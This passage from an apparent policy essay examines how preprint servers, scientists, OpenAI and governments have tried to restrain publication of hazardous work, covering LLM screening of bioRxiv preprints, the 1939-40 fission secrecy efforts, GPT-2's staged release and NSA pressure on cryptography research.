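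Arthur reports in *Transparency versus security* that the major servers have pledged not to post studies of pathogens that could cause harm. They relaxed this somewhat during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health officials needed to learn quickly about new variants. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Richard Sever, a founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, as saying that screening for dual-use papers "already happens to an extent" and that arXiv and his own servers are in regular contact.

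It is less clear how well the screening works. *Preprinting Microbiology*, an article on the growth of preprints in the field, called for servers to have transparent policies on DURC. When Greene and colleagues interviewed bioRxiv for their casebook, the server was unsure how wide a range of experts it needed.

Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* that preprints remove a safeguard, because a journal's review might catch a hazard that everyone had missed until then. But they concede that it is uncertain how reliably peer review finds dual-use risks. Few journals in Resnik's survey had a dual-use policy, so many papers probably lose little security review by being posted early. Papers bound for *Science* or an ASM journal lose more, because someone there would have checked them for security risks.

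### A screen of 52,713 preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to find out how much dual-use material is on bioRxiv. They searched titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals, along with related terms. They then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 score 1,000 of the matching papers from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. Sharma and colleagues flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was 3 or more.

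| Step | Preprints |
|---|---|
| English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025 | 52,713 |
| Papers that matched a keyword | 2,361 |
| Most recent matches, scored by the model | 1,000 |
| Flagged on at least one criterion | 232 |
| Flagged for signs of DURC | 114 |
| Flagged for signs of work on pathogens with pandemic potential | 142 |
| Flagged for details that might make misuse easier | 53 |
| Flagged in all three groups | 13 |

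As Sharma and colleagues note, a flag does not mean that a paper is dangerous. One of the pandemic criteria is only that the research involves a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely among people, so a study of a vaccine against such a virus might qualify. Their example of a flagged paper is a study of how a bat coronavirus might infect people, which is a normal question in public health. The peer-reviewed journal *PLOS Pathogens* has since published the paper.

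The scores were not very consistent. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the three rounds of scoring agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. Alpha for the 17 criteria ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. Eight criteria reached the lower threshold and none reached the higher one. The two least consistent criteria were both about practical details that could help someone misuse the work, which a screener would most want to get right.

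The choice of model made an even bigger difference. GPT-4.1 gave the 1,000 papers an average score of 1.16 across all criteria, while gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. Nobody can tell which model was more accurate without a large set of expert judgments to compare the scores with.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the test on 500 bioRxiv papers that had not matched a keyword and 500 random arXiv papers. These papers scored 0.02 and 0.001 on average, respectively. The method therefore separates research on dangerous agents from other research, but separating a dangerous paper on bird flu from a harmless one is much harder.

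The study could also have missed hazards, since it covered only titles and abstracts. The details that make a method usable are normally in the full text, the supplementary files or the code. Because every paper in the sample was already on bioRxiv, the results don't show how many papers the server's own screeners had turned away.

The study is more useful for estimating the workload. If the other keyword matches were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 550 papers over the two years, or roughly five a week. The estimate is rough because the 1,000 papers were the most recent matches, not a random sample. Still, a few trained people could read five papers a week, so the volume of submissions alone is no reason for bioRxiv to skip a closer look. The readers would still need to decide which papers were dangerous and what to do about them.

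### Where refused papers go

The best-known paper to move from one journal to another described the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. A team at the University of Alberta had built the virus from synthetic DNA and hoped to use it in a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would help someone make smallpox. Leading journals rejected the paper, and *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. Musunuri and colleagues include horsepox among the disputed cases in which editors and reviewing committees eventually favored publication.

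The earlier refusals delayed the details but did not keep them out of print. We can infer little from them about how dangerous other editors thought the paper was, since selective journals reject most submissions for ordinary scientific reasons. The press reported the synthesis in 2017, before any journal published it, so anyone following the news already knew that the virus could be built. After that, the journals could only affect who got the details. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* cites the horsepox paper as one of several that raised doubts about whether such studies were justified, and suggests that journals publish their reviewers' comments on dual-use papers so that readers can see the reasoning.

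Editors at the 2011 roundtable already saw no way to prevent rejected authors from publishing elsewhere or posting the work themselves, and they could not agree on what to do. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, since one willing outlet can make a paper public even if all the others refuse it.

On September 30, 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to discuss the same subject. WHO's meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*, still lists alternative publication routes as a weakness. The participants also discussed how journals define dual-use research differently, so that one may flag a paper that another would not. They concluded that publishers need more similar ways of assessing papers, more expertise in new fields such as AI, and better handling of sensitive data and code. Closer agreement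 would help with papers that move between these publishers, but an author could still submit to a publisher that had not taken part.

A refusal has more effect if the authors badly want to publish in that journal. The editor can then use the refusal to get a safer version, as happened when *Science* refused the first version of a paper on AI protein design. The author in Nightingale's account evidently didn't care enough about the journal to make the changes. Preprint servers have even less leverage than journals, because publishing in *Science* can advance a career, whereas most authors care little which server carries their preprint.

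### Could the servers refuse together?

James Andrew Smith and Jonas Sandbrink of the University of Oxford proposed a way around this in *PLOS Biology* in 2022. According to Arthur's article, they reasoned that there are thousands of journals but only a few prominent preprint servers, so the servers could agree on a common policy. If one server flagged a paper as potentially dangerous, the others would not post it until it had been through appropriate peer review.

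Under the proposal, a mistaken flag would do less harm than a permanent refusal, because the authors could still publish after review. But the proposal would work only if the reviewers knew how to assess security risks, and most journals in Resnik's survey had no policy for doing so. A flagged paper could wait for months and then pass a review in which nobody considered its dangers. Smith and Sandbrink recognized that peer review for risk would require more investment in biosecurity expertise.

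Smith and Sandbrink also saw that authors, who have no strong reason to prefer one server over another, could choose one outside the agreement. They wanted funders and institutions to give authors such a reason, for example by allowing researchers to post only on servers with adequate review. That would restore funders' leverage over authors, though not over researchers who pay for their own work. It also would not stop authors from putting the paper on a personal website.

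The forum post that quotes Sever suggested a simpler approach, asking arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv what they needed to screen papers properly, whether people, software or money, and then providing it. Its author admitted to having only about three hours' experience in biosecurity. Several people who replied liked the idea. One thought it could make caution about publishing more normal among scientists and give journals a model to copy, even if it rarely stopped a dangerous paper.

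Others had objections. The post's author had already raised one, that an angry scientist might respond to a refusal by putting the paper on Twitter, where it could spread much further. A commenter worried that if the servers published specific grounds for refusal, they would give attackers a list of the topics that experts consider dangerous. And if refused papers all ended up at the same alternative site, an attacker would know where to look.

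Screening might also encourage authors to disguise risky work. One commenter doubted that reviewers could identify hazardous papers accurately, and suspected that few new papers add much to the danger from those already published. Another noted that servers had no established good practices to adopt, and advised treating any service as an experiment instead of a new standard.

These objections don't all apply to the same design. A server can keep its detailed criteria private, but then authors can't tell in advance what it will refuse, and outsiders can't check whether it is being fair. A delay for review gives an angry author less reason to go public than a refusal. The doubt about accuracy is harder to answer, and the inconsistent scores in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that a language model can't yet resolve it, at least from titles and abstracts alone.

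Sharma and colleagues suggest the smaller step of having authors tick boxes to declare dual-use content when they submit a preprint. The server would post the paper anyway, and others could use the declarations to decide which papers need attention. This would take little effort, but attackers could also search for the public labels that honest authors create. The boxes would be safer if only the server's screeners could see the answers.

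Some organizations would prefer to catch problems before submission. ASM told the White House in 2023 that policies like its own should apply across scientific publishing, but that high-risk research should get extra review well before publication. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that institutions and journals review high-risk manuscripts before authors formally submit them, and that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on when to redact or delay details. Authors who accept changes at that stage have no refused manuscript to take elsewhere.

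### Code and models

Even if every journal and preprint server refused a paper, the authors could still release their software. They could upload it to GitHub, where programmers share code, or Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and no editor would read it first. Either site can remove a file after a complaint, but other users may have copied it by then.

Smith and Sandbrink warned that openly available machine-learning models could reduce the laboratory time needed to engineer pathogens. They thought it might be necessary to control access to some software and data, and suggested that funders could require researchers to store sensitive data on approved platforms. As with preprints, this would depend on the funder, because researchers can upload files to hosting sites without a grant or a journal's approval.

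Journals have some influence over whether authors release their code and data, but many use it to require release as a condition of publication, so that others can check the results. An editor who worries about a model can waive that requirement, provided the authors haven't already uploaded the model.

The screening methods would also need to change. ASM's software and the first stage of Sharma and colleagues' study both look for the names of dangerous agents, but a general program for designing proteins may not mention any. Sharma and colleagues note that new protein designs and synthetic sequences produced by AI can fall outside official rules written around particular pathogens. A screener who relied on those rules could therefore pass the paper and the model without noticing a problem.

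## How have researchers persuaded one another to hold back?

Scientists often hear about a colleague's result before any editor does, so they can ask for restraint earlier than a journal can, but they cannot enforce it. In 1939 a few physicists asked others to stop publishing on nuclear fission, but one refusal ended the attempt. A second attempt succeeded in 1940. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 while it talked to people who were building copies. One student agreed to keep his copy private, and two others released theirs.

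### Szilard's first requests

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to England to escape the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

Szilard first took out a patent, hoping to gain some control over how people used his ideas. A patent usually makes an invention more public, as Katja Grace, who studied his efforts, pointed out in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Szilard got around this by persuading the British government to declare his patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear scientists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain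 reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the version he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

In January 1939 Szilard heard in New York that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus by hitting it with neutrons. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei and keep the reaction going, which might one day be used in a power station or a bomb.

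Szilard told Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that work on fission should stay secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a possibility he considered remote, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he guessed was also working on fission. He said that perhaps somebody should prevent publication, but nobody had decided anything, and he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and didn't mention secrecy. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski now had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited. Weeks passed without a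 cable, and Kowarski recalled that they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi not to publish them. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

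When Fermi saw the French report, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because Joliot's group had not yet published the number of neutrons released by each fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought the Columbia group could put pressure on Joliot by staying silent, since they would see the French results without revealing their own. They left the decision to George Pegram, a respected senior physicist at Columbia, who took some time to decide.

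### Why Joliot's group said no

While Pegram was deciding, Szilard and his friends made Joliot a proper offer. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a close friend of Halban's, cabled it to Paris on March 31. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them until everyone was sure that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

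The plan quickly won support. Two prominent British physicists promised to help. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Denmark, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold its results. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed too. The organizers also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers and could put them in touch with anyone else working on the subject. They still lacked mainly an answer from Paris.

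Joliot discussed the cable at length with Halban and Kowarski, who later recalled their reasons for refusing. They thought that a bomb, if possible at all, was many years away and that nuclear power would come sooner. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. If others published first, the group might lose the credit as well as the money it needed to develop nuclear power.

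They also doubted that the plan would work. Nobody had tried such a pact before, and as far as they knew, only two refugees loosely attached to Columbia were behind it. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. They expected private copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union even if every laboratory kept its promise, and physicists there surely understood the importance of chain reactions already.

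A press error made it look to Joliot's group as if the Americans were already publishing the important facts. In February the news agency Science Service reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. These were a few late neutrons that could not sustain a chain reaction, but in March the agency wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. Around April 5 Joliot's group cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late." Szilard explained the mistake the next day and asked again whether they would delay publication. Joliot answered, "My opinion is to publish now."

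Pegram didn't know how many other physicists had agreed to the plan. After Joliot's refusal he decided secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to print its papers. On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their authorities. According to Weart, the paper set off official research programs in Britain and Germany and perhaps contributed to one in the Soviet Union.

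Weart believes the plan came "within an inch of success." Joliot's group thought that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. A pact between the two laboratories might therefore have kept the number of neutrons secret for some time. The secret would also have been kept from the British physicist who raised the alarm, so Britain would have been delayed as well as Germany.

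### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States mostly carried on. Szilard and Albert Einstein had helped bring about a government committee on uranium, and Szilard hoped it would do something about secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra if they held back their work, because someone without a reputation gives up more by not publishing. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested the scientists censor themselves.

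Szilard had already started with papers he could influence. In February he sent the *Physical Review* his own calculations suggesting that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal to delay printing them. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official effort to withhold papers, though none existed. Turner then asked the journal to delay his paper.

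But Szilard could approach only the authors he knew about. On June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had discussed the problem at length with Szilard, was already working on a more general solution. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and around the beginning of June he argued for censorship at a meeting of its National Research Council, which made him chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated them by mail, released the harmless ones and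 let only a limited number of researchers see the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. However, a Soviet physicist later noticed that the papers had stopped.

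Dated manuscripts protected authors' claims to have made a discovery first. But Szilard's group had offered Joliot the same protection in 1939, so that alone can't explain why Breit succeeded. Breit's bigger change was to go through the journals. His committee would see a worrying paper even if its authors didn't realize it was dangerous, as with McMillan and Abelson. Authors also didn't have to trust every rival laboratory to keep a promise, since the rivals' papers went through the same committee. And the request came from a national scientific body, so it carried more weight than one from two refugees.

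The war mattered at least as much. Breit did not need Joliot's consent, because French scientists had already stopped publishing. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis." German troops were overrunning France at the time. Weart calls the case unique for this reason, and nobody can tell whether a committee like Breit's would have worked in the spring of 1939.

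### Did the secret mislead the Germans?

The most important measurement that the physicists withheld in 1940 may have been Fermi and Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. It meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as the moderator in the kind of reactor they had in mind, slowing neutrons down without absorbing many of them. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram had changed his mind since the previous year, and he asked Fermi to keep the figure secret.

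Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. According to Weart, they then abandoned carbon for deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen found in heavy water, but never got enough of it. He writes that if Fermi's value had appeared in print, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed."

Part of this argument is quite convincing, because a published American figure that contradicted their own would have given the German scientists a good reason to repeat the measurement. It is less clear that the wrong figure led them to reject graphite. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German army scientists learned that sufficiently pure graphite could work, but thought it would cost too much to make and chose heavy water instead. If he is right, they would have learned from Fermi's paper something they found out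 anyway.

A German reactor would also have been only one step toward a bomb. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published a report by Grace on whether Szilard had reduced the danger from nuclear weapons. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

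Keeping the secret also had a drawback for the Allies. The French team had chosen deuterium too, and when it escaped to England in 1940, the British followed its lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks Fermi and Anderson's figure could have changed their approach as well.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a version about 8% of the size of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss what to do.

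By May OpenAI had settled on what it called a staged release. It put out a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between versions gave people time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research institutions studied the full model before its release.

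Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024) how unpopular the company's decision to hold back GPT-2 was. He wrote that critics saw it as odd marketing, a breach of academic norms, or the work of young people who didn't understand the world. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the site of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was more cautious. It made a case for releasing the model, but its author admitted to not knowing whether OpenAI should have done so.

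### The student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy, a student, built a model of the same size using free computing power from Google. It took him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He announced that he would release it on July 1, 2019, published a long essay defending the decision and asked anyone who disagreed to convince him that he was wrong. Six days later, he explained in another essay, *The hacker learns to trust*, why he would not release it after all. A post of the same name on the forum LessWrong quotes that essay at length.

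OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. He talked for an hour with Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. They didn't accuse him of anything. He learned that OpenAI had debated the decision internally more than its announcement suggested, and Clark told him about possible dangers of the model and how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy was grateful, but he "still wasn't really convinced to not release."

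Leahy then talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, who argued that even if GPT-2 was not dangerous, someone would eventually build a model that was, and that researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns by then. Leahy accepted this and wrote that researchers should be able to delay a release without fear of ridicule, even if their worries later prove wrong. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

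Leahy gave up less by withholding his model than it first appeared. In a separate *Addendum*, he explained that OpenAI had helped him test it and that it was much weaker than GPT-2. On three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had released. But he thought its faults were easy to fix and that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model.

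One reader suspected that Leahy was withholding the model to save face because it had failed. Leahy replied that the failure had tempted him to release it, since it removed most of the safety concerns. He called his decision mostly symbolic, a way to show good faith before somebody succeeded. His account is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the same conversations would have persuaded him to withhold a model that worked.

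Readers also argued over how much the friendly tone had mattered. One thought Leahy would have released the model out of spite if the same arguments had come as insults. The post's author pointed out that an hour of respectful conversation with OpenAI had not changed Leahy's decision. Another reader thought Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately before announcing anything. But Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement, so a private approach might not have led to the conversation that persuaded Leahy.

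By 2021, however, Leahy was part of a group trying to build a model the size of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and release it to everyone, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*.

### The copy from Brown University

In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. The company Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large version, and Grover's developers had adopted a staged release of their own for their fake-news model.

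Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two master's students at Brown, released a full-size copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce. The two students had no previous experience in language modeling, but they reproduced it by adapting Grover's code and using about $50,000 of computing power that Google provided. They expected that many others could do the same. They also argued that a large language model was the best tool for detecting text written by similar models, so releasing theirs would help defenders.

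The students had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions. OpenAI had also found such contacts difficult, because it didn't know whom to approach at other organizations and a useful conversation meant talking candidly about unreleased systems. We can't know whether an hour-long conversation like Leahy's would have changed the students' minds. Their model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of their tests, and they believed that releasing it would do good, so OpenAI would have had a harder case to make.

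Clark later suspected that the slow release had encouraged people to copy GPT-2, and that fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong if it had simply published the model. The students' training data offers some support for this. They assembled their own collection of web pages, OpenWebText, because OpenAI kept its collection private. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), OpenWebText was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February. Gokaslan said that it had become a standard because OpenAI never released the original. But people may have wanted the dataset for their research rather than to prove anybody wrong, so its popularity is weak evidence of why others copied the model.

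### How much of the feared harm appeared?

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. One of its partners, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that people could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, though this was not evidence that extremists were using it.

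The staged release of GPT-2 let researchers at Cornell University ask people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10, and the ratings helped OpenAI decide what to do.

| Version | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Released in May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| Released in August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| Released in November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the step before. This small gain made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. If it had published everything in February, it could not have used the result in its decision.

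Researchers disagreed about whether the delay was worthwhile. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

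Five years later, Clark wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed in 2019 had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He also thought they had mattered less than OpenAI feared, at least up to 2024. Misuse became common once there were simple tools that anyone could operate, whereas OpenAI had imagined what a group as skilled as itself might do with GPT-2. By Clark's rough calculation, training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, so nobody could have kept such models scarce for long.

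Little misuse of GPT-2 came to light even after anyone could download the full model. This is fairly good evidence that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, but not that withholding it prevented harm.

### What one refusal can undo

The requests were similar enough to compare, although the physicists and OpenAI were dealing with very different technologies. Ord (2022), who studied the making of the atomic bomb for lessons about other technologies, advises readers to treat that history as informative but not as an exact guide.

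| | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people asked for | A delay in printing papers on fission | Review by one committee before printing | A delay in releasing full-size copies |
| What they offered | Dated submissions and a private exchange of manuscripts | Original dates, later publication and public thanks | For Leahy, a hearing and help with testing his model |
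| What happened when someone published | The effort collapsed | The protests strengthened it | OpenAI kept to its schedule, but a full-size copy was already public |

In 1939 each laboratory's promise to hold back depended on the others doing the same. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who was helping Szilard, told a British colleague that Americans were willing to cooperate but could lose out if scientists abroad went on publishing. Once Joliot refused, everyone else had a reason to publish too. The situation combined the unilateralist's curse with a race for credit.

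The 1940 letter from Berkeley did less damage than the Brown students' release of their copy of GPT-2, because the bomb did not depend on a single secret. The letter gave away one step, but the physicists still had Turner's paper and Fermi's measurement to protect, and the scare helped Breit win support. GPT-2 was closer to a single secret. After the students released their copy, OpenAI could no longer keep a model of that kind from the public. It continued its staged release because the plan had never depended on anyone else promising to hold back, and because it wanted to show other developers what a complete staged release looked like.

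Persuading one person can also achieve very little when others are free to act. If Leahy's model had worked as well as GPT-2, his decision would have kept a full-size copy off the internet for less than two months, from July 1 until the students at Brown released theirs in August.

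## How have governments negotiated with cryptographers over publication?

Governments can apply more pressure than OpenAI, which could only ask other developers to wait. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own messages, has tried several kinds of pressure on cryptographers since 1977. The agency once did almost all the serious work on cryptography in the United States. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. Better codes could protect a bank's customers, but also a foreign embassy whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

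### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that published much of the new research. He warned that US arms export rules covered technical information about cryptography, so authors who published abroad or spoke at international meetings without a license might be breaking the law. The society was due to hold a symposium at Cornell University that October. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member from his home address, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee that investigated agreed.

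Hellman was due to present work at Cornell with two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. Stanford's lawyer told him the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but could not promise to defend the students. Hellman gave the talks himself while the students stood beside him. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had just invented RSA, which became the best-known public-key system. They had offered to mail their paper to anyone who asked, and thousands of people did. MIT delayed the mailing for several months while it took legal advice.

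The government prosecuted nobody, and its legal position was weak. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that using the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional. Most researchers did not hear about this opinion for roughly two years, so they kept worrying that the rules would be used against them.

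Patent law gave the NSA a firmer legal basis. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows certain applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeyed could go to prison for two years and pay a $10,000 fine.

In April 1978 two groups of inventors received such orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device with a graduate student, using a federal grant for unclassified research. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had invented a voice scrambler for radios and telephones, which they hoped to sell to the public for about $100.

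Davida and Nicolai both protested their secrecy orders in public. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, complained to the federal officials responsible and argued that a university researcher deserved some kind of hearing before being put under one. The government withdrew Davida's order in June. Nicolai went to the press and to politicians, and got his lifted in October. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, blamed a bureaucratic error for Davida's order but defended Nicolai's as a closer call on which his staff had disagreed.

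It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the protests and how much to the weakness of the orders. Davida's device came from open academic work, and an order can't make people forget ideas they have already heard. But inventors who receive a secrecy order and quietly obey it don't appear in any history, so these two cases probably make the orders look easier to defeat than they were.

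### Inman proposes a review

Inman then changed his approach. In the autumn of 1978 he gave an interview to *Science*, an unusual step for the head of such a secretive agency. He said he wanted a dialogue with researchers, and he met some of them in person. But in a speech in January 1979 he still argued that publishing some cryptographic research could damage national security, and that the country might need a law to restrict it.

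The NSA also tried to gain influence through research grants. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, which funded most academic work on cryptography, told Adleman that the NSA wanted to pay for part of his research. He refused, fearing that the agency would have a say in what he could publish.

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group that year. Its members came from universities and scientific societies, and included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. Baum, who had protested against Davida's secrecy order, co-chaired it. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send the NSA their manuscripts before publication. The agency would tell them if it wanted changes or a delay, and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed.

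An author who disagreed with the NSA could turn to a committee of five people. The NSA's director would choose two of them, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from nominees of the National Academy of Sciences. The members would hold security clearances so they could hear the arguments that the agency would not give the author. The committee could only advise, and authors could ignore both it and the NSA.

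Davida was the only member to dissent. In a minority report he argued that cryptography could not be separated from the rest of computer science, so any restraint would spread to research on other subjects. He also argued that businesses and citizens needed good encryption as more of their records moved onto computers, and that researchers abroad would continue their work anyway. He feared that scientists would lose their freedom through a series of small concessions. If the NSA wanted to protect its advantage, he wrote, it should do so by staying ahead of everyone else.

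Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA during the 1980s, and the agency asked for changes to only a small share of them. This is mildly reassuring about how the NSA used the scheme, and Davida's worst fears did not come true. But submission was voluntary, and researchers who expected trouble had a good reason not to take part, so the small number of requests is little evidence of what the agency would have done with the papers it never received.

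In January 1982, Inman, by then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told a scientific meeting that researchers in other fields should accept something similar to the cryptographers' voluntary arrangement, or they might face a wave of public anger and much harsher laws. The arrangement had always depended partly on this threat, which weakened as the decade went on because Congress never passed the harsher laws.

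### An order to Israelis and a leak from Xerox

In January 1987 the Patent Office issued another secrecy order, this time at the US Army's request. It covered a method for proving one's identity without revealing the secret used to prove it. Shamir, who had moved from MIT to the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had developed the method with his colleagues Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige. The order required them to warn every American who had learned of the work that disclosing it was a crime.

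All three were Israeli citizens who had done the research in Israel, and they had already described it at conferences, including one in California. The government withdrew the order after American researchers objected. By several accounts the NSA helped get it lifted, which is plausible because the agency had spent years building relations with these researchers and the Army's order threatened to undo that work.

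In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption methods designed to run quickly in ordinary software. Merkle, by then at the company's research center in Palo Alto, had written the paper, and Xerox had sent it to the agency. Xerox did a great deal of business with the government, and it agreed to the request.

But the paper had already gone to outside reviewers, and one of them gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on an internet discussion group in July 1989. Merkle does not seem to have wanted it posted. The authorities took no action against Gilmore, and Merkle presented a version of the work at a major conference the following year.

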